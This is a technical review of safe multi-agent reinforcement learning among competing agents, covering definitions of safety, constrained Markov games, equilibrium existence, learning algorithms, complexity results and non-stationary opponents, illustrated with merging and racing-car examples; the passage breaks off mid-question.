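# Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Competition: Open Problems and Benchmark Design

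## What does it mean for a competing agent to be safe?

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several learning agents can act in one environment without causing harm. Most of this research deals with agents that work as a team. A smaller part deals with agents that compete, such as racing cars, and researchers in this area use the word "safe" in different ways. Some call a car safe if it does not crash, while others call a poker program safe if it does not lose money in the long run.

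### Learning agents and games

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the agent's total reward per attempt, averaged over many attempts.

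When two cars are heading for the same gap in traffic, what happens to each depends on both. Researchers model this as a Markov game, in which several agents act in a shared, changing state and each collects its own reward. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, studied a fuller version called the double merge, where cars arrive from the left and right and some on each side must cross to the other. They trained their agents partly by self-play, which means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. One set of cars learned while a second set served as reference players, and the sets then swapped roles, for ten rounds. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020) reports that agents trained by self-play on a simulated highway merge learned to yield, overtake and drive defensively.

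In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss. Traffic is a general-sum game, where this need not hold. Two cars may want the same gap, but both lose if they crash. In a merging task from *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (2024), two cars must cooperate to merge without a collision, but are also deliberately made to compete for a bonus that goes to the first to cross a finish line.

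The contest over the gap has the structure of Chicken, a classic game about two drivers who head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. In *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022), each car gets 0 if both yield and −10 if both go. If only one yields, it gets −1 and the other gets +1. A best response is the policy that does best against a given, fixed opponent. Here, going is the best response to a car that always yields, and yielding is the best response to a car that always goes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Chicken has three. In two of them, one car yields and the other goes, and in the third, each car yields with probability 0.9. This probability follows from the payoffs, because if the other car yields with probability q, yielding earns −(1 − q) on average and going earns q − 10(1 − q), and these are equal only at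 q = 0.9. Two cars that both play this way crash in one of every hundred meetings on average.

Two-player zero-sum games allow a firmer kind of statement. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the highest average payoff a player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the opponent can hold that player. This number is the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, define the exploitability of a policy σ as

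expl(σ) = v − min u(σ, σ′)

where v is the value, u is the average payoff, and the minimum runs over every policy σ′ that the opponent could play. Exploitability is thus how far a policy's payoff against its worst-case opponent falls below the value of the game.

Suppose the two cars are racing. The rear car chooses whether to overtake on the inside or the outside, and the front car chooses which side to block. The front car earns +1 if the sides match and −1 if they do not. The value of the game is 0, and the front car can guarantee that expected payoff by blocking each side half the time. If it blocks the inside 70% of the time, a rear car that always goes outside reduces the front car's expected payoff to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the front car's exploitability is 0.4.

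### Four meanings of "safe"

The usual meaning in safe reinforcement learning is that a stated cost stays below a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, take it as their default. Alongside the reward the agent receives a cost c, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and its policy has to satisfy

E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

The left side is the expected total cost, with later costs weighted less by the discount factor γ, and d is the limit the designer sets. (With several agents, the same kind of condition turns a Markov game into a constrained Markov game.) Because the condition applies to an average, a car can crash and still meet it if it crashes rarely enough.

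A stricter requirement is that the agent never enters a forbidden state. For example, its distance to the next car must stay above a minimum at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce such requirements from outside the learned policy, for instance with a safety filter, which replaces any proposed action that could lead to a safety violation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explained in 2016 why learning alone is a poor way to meet such requirements. An accident with probability p and penalty r lowers the expected reward by only p × r. If that product is small, training may favour a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres. Pushing p down to one in a billion requires a penalty far larger than a billion, which makes the reward so variable (its variance grows roughly as p × r²) that the agent can hardly learn from it. They proposed learning only the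 tactical choices, such as which cars to let through, and leaving the path itself to a planner with fixed safety constraints. Kamran, Ren and Lauer (2021), in *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning*, similarly complain that learned driving policies reduce the expected number of collisions "but still tolerate them".

With other drivers on the road, however, "never" is more than any one car can promise. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point to a car in the middle of a busy highway with neighbours on every side. No action it takes can ensure that none of them hits it, and to avoid such positions altogether it would have to stay in the parking lot. The three, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore proposed a weaker promise under the name Responsibility-Sensitive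 Safety: the car will never *cause* an accident. For a car that follows another in a single lane, their minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front car, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. As an illustration, let both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then about 40 metres. If the rear car allows for arbitrarily hard braking in front, the distance grows to about 65 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that driving on that assumption does not allow a normal flow of traffic. If it keeps to 40 metres and the front car brakes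 harder than 8, the proof fails and the cars may collide. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) supports the same retreat, on the ground that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is neither meaningful nor possible.

A promise not to cause accidents is close to another meaning of safety, that the agent harms neither its opponents nor bystanders. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based their model on the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care in acts that could harm others. The important choice is whose damage counts. In a constrained Markov game, each agent can have its own cost functions. If the designer includes only the agent's own collisions in them, a policy that squeezes a rival into the barrier without touching it incurs no penalty. Requiring that a car affect nobody would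 be too strict, since it could then change lanes only into a gap so wide that no one behind had to slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this reading because such a car would block traffic. They would have regulators set the numbers that define the limits of reasonable care.

Game theorists use "safe" in a different sense. In a two-player zero-sum game, they call a policy safe if it earns at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does, and ε-safe if it falls short by at most ε. A safe policy in this sense has zero exploitability.

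Safety matters in poker because an equilibrium policy tends to be overly conservative against weak opponents and so misses chances to exploit them, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*. A best response to an estimated model of the opponent, however, is vulnerable to errors in the estimate. Ganzfried and Sandholm had conjectured that there was no middle way, but they found one in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). By Jeary and Turrini's account, their method depends on gifts, which the opponent makes when it plays something that is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium policies. The agent tracks how much it has gained from gifts above the value of the game and risks no more than that amount.

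The blocking game above has no gifts, because inside and outside are equally good choices against a front car that blocks each side half the time. Suppose the rear car can also stay behind, which gives the front car +1 whichever side it blocks. Each time the rear car stays behind, it makes a gift of 1. The front car can then play one round with the policy of always blocking the inside, which has exploitability 1, and still expect at least the value of the game overall. In large games nobody can compute the exact equilibrium needed to measure gifts (two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points), so Jeary and Turrini use a less demanding benchmark, the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting policy.

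The definition does not carry over directly outside two-player zero-sum games. In Chicken, always yielding gives the best guaranteed payoff, never less than −1, whereas the equilibrium mixture earns −1.9 on average against an opponent that never yields. Ganzfried proposes a compromise in which the agent assumes that its opponent tries to hurt it with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response. In his example, the equilibrium mixture remains the right policy for ε up to 0.1, and from 0.1 upwards the agent should always yield. He adds that the "irrational" opponent may just see different payoffs in the same game.

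"Safe" can mean that an agent avoids physical harm or that opponents can't easily exploit it, and the two meanings are confused because both can apply to the same experiment. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* calls an algorithm safe because its expected payoff exceeds the minimax payoff with high probability, and then tests it on a robot that plays table tennis with a human. That definition doesn't cover whether the racket might hit the person. The abstract of *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* begins with robots that operate safely in complicated scenarios, but then addresses a different danger, that an agent which adapts to beat one opponent becomes easier for others to exploit.

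### The two cars under each meaning

A small change to the payoffs shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose a contest's organisers score only who gets the gap: +1 for the car that takes it, −1 for the car that yields to it, and 0 if both yield or both crash. The game is now zero-sum with a value of 0. Simple arithmetic gives the results for three policies.

| Policy | Crash rate against a copy of itself | Crash rate against a car that always goes | Exploitability |
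|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Yield nine times in ten | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Always go | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The car that always goes is perfectly safe in the game-theoretic sense, but it crashes whenever it meets another car that always goes. The car that always yields never crashes in this game, but it is maximally exploitable. With Ganzfried's payoffs, where each side loses 10 in a crash, always yielding instead has the best guaranteed payoff. A payoff guarantee therefore protects people and property only to the extent that the reward includes damage to them.

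The middle row shows how a cost limit differs from a ban. Suppose the limit is two crashes per hundred meetings. A car that yields nine times in ten crashes about once per hundred meetings with a copy of itself, which is within the limit but would break a ban. Against a car that always goes, the same policy crashes about ten times per hundred meetings, five times the limit. Whether an agent meets a cost limit depends on both the agent and its opponents, so a crash rate means little unless the opponents are also reported.

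The table does not include harm to others. If one car takes the gap so late that the other brakes hard and a third rear-ends the braking car, the car that cut in still wins the point with a collision cost of zero, because it touched nobody. Conversely, a careful driver rammed from the side has been in a collision without being at fault.

### What competition adds

An agent learning alone to avoid a cliff faces a fixed hazard. Teammates move, but in cooperative safe learning, as Kushwaha and colleagues describe it, the agents share a reward and typically all have an interest in satisfying every constraint. A competitor may have no such interest, and while it is still learning, it also keeps changing the problem the agent has to solve.

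An opponent can exploit the agent's caution. In Chicken, a car that knows its rival will always yield takes the gap and earns 1, whereas it would earn −0.1 in the mixed-strategy equilibrium. In a race, an opponent can move into the 40 metres that a careful car leaves in front of itself. Excessive caution in ordinary traffic is mostly a nuisance to other drivers, but in a contest it makes the agent lose, so training that rewards winning will tend to remove it.

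An opponent may also try to provoke violations, which ordinary drivers have little reason to do. If the rules disqualify whichever car is at fault, a rival gains from any manoeuvre that leaves the agent no way to avoid blame, such as braking harder than the agent's safe distance allows for. Which manoeuvres do this depends on fault attribution, the rule that decides which agent is responsible for a violation involving several. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for example, forbids reckless cutting in, so a car that forces its way into the 40-metre gap and then brakes could not count on the blame falling on the car behind.

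Finally, a competitor doesn't have to help the agent avoid accidents. Much of the safety on the road comes from drivers making room for each other, and designers rely on this. The agent of Kamran and colleagues infers from the recent motion of nearby cars which drivers are cooperative, and merges faster as a result. In the *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* task, the leading car is supposed to keep its speed up so that the other has space to join. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can show that there would be no accidents only by assuming that every road user follows their rules. How much of this help remains under competition depends on what the opponent stands to lose. A rival that would also lose 10 in a crash has a reason to avoid one, even if it exploits the agent's avoidance of crashes to get the gap. A rival whose reward doesn't include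 the crash has no such reason, and an agent trained among cooperative drivers would be unprepared for it. Kushwaha and colleagues report that most existing work on safe multi-agent learning addresses cooperative settings.

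## How is safe competition written as mathematics, and when does it have a solution?

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with safety limits. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, define it for n agents that act for a fixed number of steps. At each step every agent chooses an action, and the state and all the actions together determine the rewards, the costs and the chances of each possible next state. Let π = (π₁, …, πₙ) stand for the agents' policies taken together, Vᵢ(π) for agent i's expected total reward, and Cⱼ(π) for the expected total of the j-th cost, for example the expected number of crashes. The joint policy π is feasible if

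Cⱼ(π) ≤ αⱼ for every j

where the designer sets the limits αⱼ. Each agent tries to make its own Vᵢ as large as possible while the joint policy stays feasible.

Each agent's permitted actions therefore depend on the other agents. A speed limit applies to each car separately, but Alatur and colleagues point out that whether an action causes a collision at an intersection depends on the actions of every car there. They call constraints that depend on the agents' joint actions coupled. Coupling causes most of the difficulties below, which get worse when the agents have opposed interests.

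### Limits on the average and limits at every moment

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, use the stricter kind of limit, which requires every state the agents visit to be safe. To meet it, the agents must also avoid states where nothing has gone wrong yet but a violation can no longer be prevented. For example, a car that is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a wall is 10 metres ahead, the car has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

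The agents therefore have to stay inside a smaller region, which control theorists call a controlled invariant set. From any state in it, some policy keeps the system safe for ever. Li and Azizan find the set for a given joint policy by computing

V(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ⁺¹ h(xₜ)

Here h is the safety margin, which is negative when the agents violate the condition, and xₜ is the state they reach t steps after x. The discount factor γ makes the calculation converge and does not affect the sign of V(x). If V(x) is at least zero, the policy never violates the condition from x onwards.

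Li and Azizan assume that all agents cooperate to stay inside this set. A rival might not, which makes the set smaller. For example, suppose one car follows 30 metres behind another, both at 20 metres per second. They can stay safe indefinitely if the front car keeps its speed. If the front car might brake hard, 30 metres is less than the 40 that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires with the figures used earlier.

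*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* studies games with a related requirement, that the limits hold at all times and not just on average. Its polynomial-time method replaces the limits with restrictions on which actions are available in each state. The resulting equilibria are approximately feasible, so they may exceed the limits slightly. Li and Azizan also replace limits with action restrictions, but their guarantee covers only agents that share a single reward.

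### Two merging cars with a shared crash limit

A generalized Nash equilibrium is a feasible joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while keeping the joint policy feasible. Unlike in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the alternatives available to each agent depend on the other agents' policies.

Two merging cars show what this does to a contest. Car 1 goes with probability p and car 2 with probability q. A car that goes while the other yields earns 1, a car that yields while the other goes loses 1, and both earn 0 if both go or both yield. Car 1 then earns on average

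p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

and car 2 earns q − p, so the game is zero-sum. Without a limit, each car does best by always going, and they crash every time. Now suppose the organisers allow a crash in at most one meeting in twenty. The crash probability is pq, so the limit is pq ≤ 0.05.

At any pair with pq = 0.05, such as p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, car 1 could earn more only by raising p and car 2 only by raising q, and either change would break the limit. Every such pair is therefore a generalized Nash equilibrium. There are no other equilibria, because when pq < 0.05 at least one car can still go more often. Across these equilibria, car 1's payoff runs from −0.95 (p = 0.05, q = 1) to +0.95 (p = 1, q = 0.05), and it is 0 where both cars go with probability 0.224.

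All of these outcomes are stable and equally safe, but they differ about as much as outcomes in this game can. The advantage goes to the car that first commits to going. If car 1 can show that it will always go, car 2 may go in only one meeting in twenty, and car 1 collects 0.95. If the limit must hold at every moment, pq must be 0, and the only equilibria left are the two in which one car always goes and the other always yields.

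If neither car can commit, the outcome may depend on accidents of training, such as how fast each car learns. Suppose both cars start with a 0.1 probability of going and raise it steadily until they reach the limit. If they learn at the same speed, they end with equal probabilities. If car 1 learns twice as fast, it ends at 0.270 and car 2 at 0.185, and car 1 receives about 0.085 per meeting from then on. These results assume that both cars obey the limit. If car 2 ignores it and always goes while car 1 still obeys it, car 1 receives −0.95.

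### Why there is no longer a value

In an ordinary zero-sum game, choosing second never hurts, because the second player knows the first player's policy and still has every option. Car 1 can therefore secure at least as much by choosing second as by choosing first, and the minimax theorem shows that the two amounts are equal.

Because the players share a limit, the first player's choice removes options from the second. Car 1 can guarantee itself +0.95 if it chooses first, but gets −0.95 if car 2 does. This reverses the usual max-min inequality, under which choosing first is never an advantage, so the game has no single value and exploitability is undefined.

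*Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang, 2021) shows that the inequality can fail even when the limits are linear rather than curved. For example, if the rule for the two cars were p + q ≤ 1, the car that committed first would earn 1, and every pair with p + q = 1 would be an equilibrium.

The minimax theorem holds again when each side's safe choices do not depend on what the other side chooses. The organisers could replace pq ≤ 0.05 with two separate rules, p ≤ a and q ≤ 0.05/a, for some a between 0.05 and 1. The crash probability still cannot exceed 0.05. Each car goes as often as its own rule permits, the order of choice no longer matters, and the game has the value a − 0.05/a. A car that exceeds its own limit has broken the rules whatever the other car did, so fault is easy to attribute.

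But the organisers now decide who wins through their choice of a. The game is even when a = 0.224, but car 1 earns 0.4 per meeting when a = 0.5. Traffic law similarly favours some drivers when it gives one road the right of way. Separate rules also forbid some safe combinations. For example, under the even split, car 1 is not allowed to go more often even if car 2 always yields.

### When an equilibrium exists

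The merging game has too many equilibria, but other games with shared limits may have none. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) compares the two classical guarantees that an equilibrium exists, both for games played once.

Rosen proved in 1965 that an equilibrium exists under shared limits if each player's payoff is concave in its own choice (linear payoffs count) and the feasible region is convex. A region is convex if any mixture of two feasible points is also feasible. The merging game's region is not convex. The pairs (1, 0.05) and (0.05, 1) are feasible, but their midpoint is not, because each car then goes with probability 0.525 and they crash in 28% of meetings.

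Debreu's 1952 theorem allows each player its own limits but assumes that every player has a permitted choice whatever the others do. The merging cars meet this condition because either can always yield. Jordan and Kamgarpour consider it restrictive for safety, since violations by some players may leave others with no permitted response. The hemmed-in highway car of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, for example, has no permitted response.

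Jordan and Kamgarpour need neither assumption when the players share the limits. Each limit must be well behaved in each player's own choice when the others' choices are held fixed, and a player at the edge of the feasible region must always be able to move back from it. The limit pq ≤ 0.05 meets both conditions. They show what can go wrong at the edge with the rule (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) ≥ 0. When x₁ = ½, the second player may choose any x₂, but as soon as x₁ rises above ½, every x₂ below ½ breaks the rule. The second player's best response can then jump, but the usual existence proofs require it to change smoothly.

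If the players have separate limits and no such conditions hold, there may be no equilibrium. For example, if a pursuer must stay within five metres of an evader and the evader must stay at least ten metres from the pursuer, no pair of policies satisfies both limits.

Altman and Shwartz (2000), in *Constrained Markov Games*, extended constrained equilibria to Markov games with finitely many states and actions. They gave conditions under which an equilibrium exists in stationary policies, which choose an action based only on the current state. The main assumption in this line of work is the Slater condition. As stated in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023), it requires that each player has a policy that satisfies its own constraints with some margin, whatever policies the others use.

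A later theorem in *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* shows that such a proof may need several more conditions. Each player has its own state, which the others do not influence. Under any stationary policy, that state must keep returning to the same group of states in the long run. Players must not use the costs they incur to infer what the others are doing. Each player must also have one fixed policy that meets its limits by a margin η whatever the others do. Without this last condition, the proof can fail even for a single player. Singh and Hemachandra note in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria of some constrained stochastic games* (2012) that a player whose constraints do not depend on the other's strategy does not need that condition.

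In the merging game, always yielding meets the crash limit with a margin of 0.05, so the condition holds. In a race, it holds only if each car has a way to stay within its limits that no opponent can block. This assumption is especially demanding in competition, because a rival that gains when the agent breaks a limit has a reason to block the agent's safe options. If the rival can block them all, the existence theorems do not establish whether the game has a solution.

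Under suitable conditions, a single agent with cost limits can do as well with a stationary policy as with any other. In games, according to Altman et al. (2008), equilibrium strategies may in general depend on the whole history of play, so researchers have looked for special structures in which simpler policies suffice. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau found one in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021), where two players with separate interests contribute additively to the rewards and state transitions. A collision hardly fits this structure because it depends on the combination of both cars' actions.

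### Learning algorithms and their conditions

Proving that an equilibrium exists does not show how to reach it. The main result on learning an equilibrium when players' interests conflict is *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023). It studies a zero-sum game in which the two players do not know in advance how their actions change the state. They share one limit, which requires the sum of their expected costs to stay below b. The algorithm adds a penalty to both players' objectives and raises its weight while they exceed the limit. Ding and colleagues note that when either player could have caused the excess, one has to choose whom to penalize, and they penalize both.

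The guarantee depends on a strong assumption, that each player moves through its own states and the other player cannot affect that movement. This suits two firms that draw on a common budget, the kind of limit Ding and colleagues have in mind, but not cars that can block or hit each other. The guarantee also requires the limit to be a sum, whereas the crash probability pq is a product.

For this setting they prove that two quantities grow no faster than √T over T episodes, up to a constant factor. One is regret, which measures how far the players fall short of an equilibrium computed in hindsight. The other is the total violation,

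Violation(T) = max(0, Σₜ (Gₜ + Hₜ − b))

where Gₜ and Hₜ are the two players' expected costs in episode t. The average excess per episode thus shrinks towards zero, which sounds reassuring. But suppose the total excess after 10,000 episodes is 100. The average is only 0.01, yet the total is compatible with 100 episodes that each exceeded the limit by a full unit. Safe episodes also cancel unsafe ones in the sum. If the limit is 1 and the cost alternates between 0 and 2, the total violation never exceeds 1, although half the episodes cost twice the permitted amount. A bound of this form therefore protects no single episode.

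Small regret and small violation also don't determine which car wins. The merging game with the rule p + q ≤ 1 fits the format of Ding and colleagues. In this game, the regret is the sum of 1 − (p + q) over the episodes, and the violation is the sum of p + q − 1. If both are small, the average of p + q is close to 1, but neither includes p − q, which the cars are competing over.

Alatur and colleagues allow agents to affect each other's states, but they study only potential games. In a potential game, there is a single function Φ of the joint policy such that whenever one agent changes its policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own payoff. All games with a shared reward are potential games, and so are some games between rivals, such as the merging game, where Φ = p + q. The game in which a front car tries to block the side that a rear car chooses is not a potential game. In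 every combination of sides, one of the two cars gains by switching, so the switches form a cycle. Φ would have to rise at each step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Many contests have cycles like this.

Any feasible joint policy that maximises Φ is an equilibrium. One way to find such a policy is to replace the limit with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, find the best joint policy for each λ, and take the λ that gives the lowest optimum. For a single agent, this optimum equals the best result that the limit permits, a property called strong duality. Alatur and colleagues prove that strong duality can fail in constrained potential games.

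A variant of the merging game shows why. Suppose that, besides the crash limit, each car may go at most half the time. A traffic light that lets the cars through alternately meets every limit without a crash and gives p + q = 1. Cars that choose independently can do no better than p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, which gives 0.6. The price method gives 1, because it evaluates joint policies as though one controller could coordinate both cars. If each car then goes half the time without a traffic light, they crash in a quarter of their meetings, which is five times the limit. Alatur and colleagues therefore warn that duality-based methods may return unsafe solutions.

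Their algorithm does not use Lagrange multipliers. It starts from a feasible joint policy. In each round, every agent computes its best permitted policy while the others hold theirs fixed, and only the agent with the most to gain switches. The joint policy stays feasible throughout, and the process ends close to an equilibrium. In the merging game, suppose both cars start by always yielding. Each could gain 1 by always going, so the algorithm breaks the tie arbitrarily. The car it picks always goes from then on, and the other may rise only to 0.05, so the tie-break puts the first car ahead by 0.95. The algorithm also requires competitors to take turns and freeze their policies in between, which they have little reason to agree to.

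Jordan and Kamgarpour also study potential games, but all players update at once instead of taking turns. Each player sees only how its own payoff and the shared limits respond to small changes in its choice. A logarithmic penalty that grows without bound near the limits keeps the players within them. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove convergence for single-shot games in which the players know these rates of change exactly, and they simulate a cooperative game and a traffic-routing game with capacity limits. The players still need a feasible starting point, and finding one can be NP-hard when the feasible region is not convex.

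Li and Azizan's method does not require a safe starting policy. The agents maximise the reward inside the controlled invariant set and reduce the violation outside it. They update one after another, so with five agents and ten actions each, a full round of updates compares 50 options per state instead of 100,000. Each agent can accept the others' updates because they all share a reward. When rewards are opposed, an update that helps one agent hurts another, and the convergence proof no longer applies.

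| Algorithm | Rewards | Limit | Main requirement | Handles the merging game with pq ≤ 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Zero-sum | Sum of both sides' expected costs | Neither player affects how the other's state changes | No |
| Alatur and colleagues | Any that have a potential | Shared expected costs | Feasible start, players take turns | Yes |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Any that have a potential, in single-shot games | Shared limits | Feasible start, exact gradients | Yes |
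| Li and Azizan | One shared reward | Every visited state | Deterministic movement | No |

None of these algorithms covers two racing cars that can touch, have opposed interests and lack a common potential. In their survey, Kushwaha and colleagues similarly call algorithms for constrained Nash equilibria "not well-developed" and list safe learning among competitors as one of five open problems. They explain that methods for teams do not carry over directly because competitors have no joint objective to improve. They add that if other agents act recklessly, an agent may be unable to guarantee its own safety without giving up too much reward.

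### How hard the general problem is

Better algorithms may help, but complexity theory limits how much we can expect from them. Finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve the hardest ones.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies zero-sum games in which the payoff need not be convex or concave, as when the players adjust the weights of neural networks. It shows that under coupled limits, where each player's permitted choices depend on the other's, it is PPAD-hard to find even a local solution, from which neither player can gain much by a small permitted change.

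Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, gave a simpler proof and showed that the problem's difficulty depends on the form of the limits. If the payoff is linear in each player's choice and the players share a convex feasible region, efficient methods exist. With the same payoffs, the problem becomes PPAD-hard if each player has its own limit that depends on the other's choice. In the proof, one player's limit forces it to copy the other's choice exactly, so the other player in effect plays against itself, which allows a simple game to encode a hard problem.

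The efficient methods for shared convex regions find some equilibrium. Finding the best commitment for the player who chooses first is a separate problem. Tsaknakis and colleagues show that this problem can be NP-hard with coupled linear limits, even for very well-behaved payoffs.

Coupling is not the only source of the difficulty, though this was not known until 2026. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that local solutions are PPAD-hard to find even when neither player's choice limits the other's. Therefore, although separate safety rules restore the merging game's value, they do not make equilibria easy to find for neural-network policies in general. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) extended the result to quadratic payoffs and to zero-sum games between two teams in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization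 for Quadratic Polynomials*.

These theorems concern the worst case and do not show that a typical race is hard. The merging game took only a few lines of algebra to solve. Most of the 2026 constructions also need a number of variables that grows with the size of the problem, but *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) gives a hardness result for just two dimensions, so small contests may be hard too. This result is CLS-hardness, which is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness because CLS is a subclass of PPAD.

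## What happens to safety when the opponents keep changing?

Agents in training are rarely at an equilibrium, where no agent has a reason to change its policy. Each agent updates its policy many times, and every update changes the problem the others are learning to solve. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Because of it, a car can meet its crash limit one day and exceed it the next, even if its own policy hasn't changed.

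### Other learners as part of the environment

Suppose one car is learning and has one rival. In state s the learner takes action a, and the rival takes action b with probability μ(b|s). The next state s′ and the safety cost depend on both actions. The learner controls only its own action, so the environment it faces is an average over what the rival might do:

P_μ(s′|s, a) = Σ_b μ(b|s) P(s′|s, a, b)

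c_μ(s, a) = Σ_b μ(b|s) c(s, a, b)

The rival's policy μ appears in both lines, so when the rival updates μ, the learner's transitions and costs change too. In the merging game, if the learner goes and the rival yields 90% of the time, they crash in 10% of meetings. If the rival learns to yield only half the time, the same action leads to a crash in 50%. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can likewise change because others update, even if its own policy and the underlying game stay fixed.

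Convergence proofs for a single learner assume that these transitions and rewards do not change. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, explains that an agent that treats the others as a fixed part of its environment may never converge, although this approach often works well enough in practice. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that agents can adapt to one another endlessly.

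Safety methods that learn from experience have the same weakness, because they estimate the agent's cost from past matches against policies that its rivals may since have replaced. If the rivals have become more aggressive, the estimate is too low, and training keeps a policy that now breaks the cost limit.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) sorts responses to changing opponents into five groups. An algorithm can ignore the changes, forget old data, prepare for a chosen class of opponents, learn a model of each opponent, or model opponents that also model the agent. Most of the experiments below take the third approach and differ in how they choose the opponents.

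### Why learning can go in circles

The blocking game from the first section shows how a cycle arises. The front car blocks the inside with probability p and the rear car goes inside with probability q, so the front car's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). With y = 2p − 1 and x = 2q − 1, the payoff is xy. The front car chooses y to maximize it, and the rear car chooses x to minimize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both cars pick each side half the time.

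Suppose both cars learn by gradient steps of size η and update at the same moment:

x′ = x − ηy

y′ = y + ηx

The cross terms cancel in the squared distance from the equilibrium, which leaves

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore moves the pair further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the cars circle it about once every 63 steps and end each circle about 37% further out. This is the side-switching cycle from the previous section, with widening swings. A smaller step only slows the spiral. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that this example diverges for every learning rate, and *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves the corresponding result for unconstrained bilinear games, in which the payoff is linear in each player's choice. Probabilities must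 stay between 0 and 1, so in the actual blocking game the cars stop spiralling outwards but keep circling.

Suppose a blocked rear car hits the front car one time in ten. At the equilibrium, the sides match half the time, so the crash rate is 5%. If the cars circle at distance 1 from the equilibrium, the probability of a match swings between 25% and 75%, and the crash rate between 2.5% and 7.5%. With a limit of 5%, the cars are safe for half of each cycle and unsafe for the other half. A single safety test would pass or fail them depending on when it took place.

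It helps a little if the cars update in turn, with the second responding to the first car's new choice. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows that the pair then stays within a bounded distance but still does not settle. According to *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025), the average of the policies over T such steps approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, if the equilibrium gives every action a positive probability and the steps are small enough. But the car on the track uses one policy at a time. Drawing a past policy at random before each race would reproduce the average over many races, though the policy in any single race could still come from an unsafe part of the cycle.

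Another remedy is an optimistic update, which uses the previous gradient to predict the next one. On the payoff xy with η = 0.1, the squared distance to the equilibrium then shrinks by about 1% per step. This result assumes a bilinear game in which both cars use the update, but nobody can require a competitor to use it, and a race between neural networks is not bilinear.

### How little a measured cost says about a changed opponent

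Suppose we test an agent against a rival and estimate its expected discounted cost as J. The rival then trains a little more, which shifts its action probabilities in every state by at most ε in total variation. We can therefore pair the old and new rival so that, in any given state, they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. How much can the agent's expected discounted cost change?

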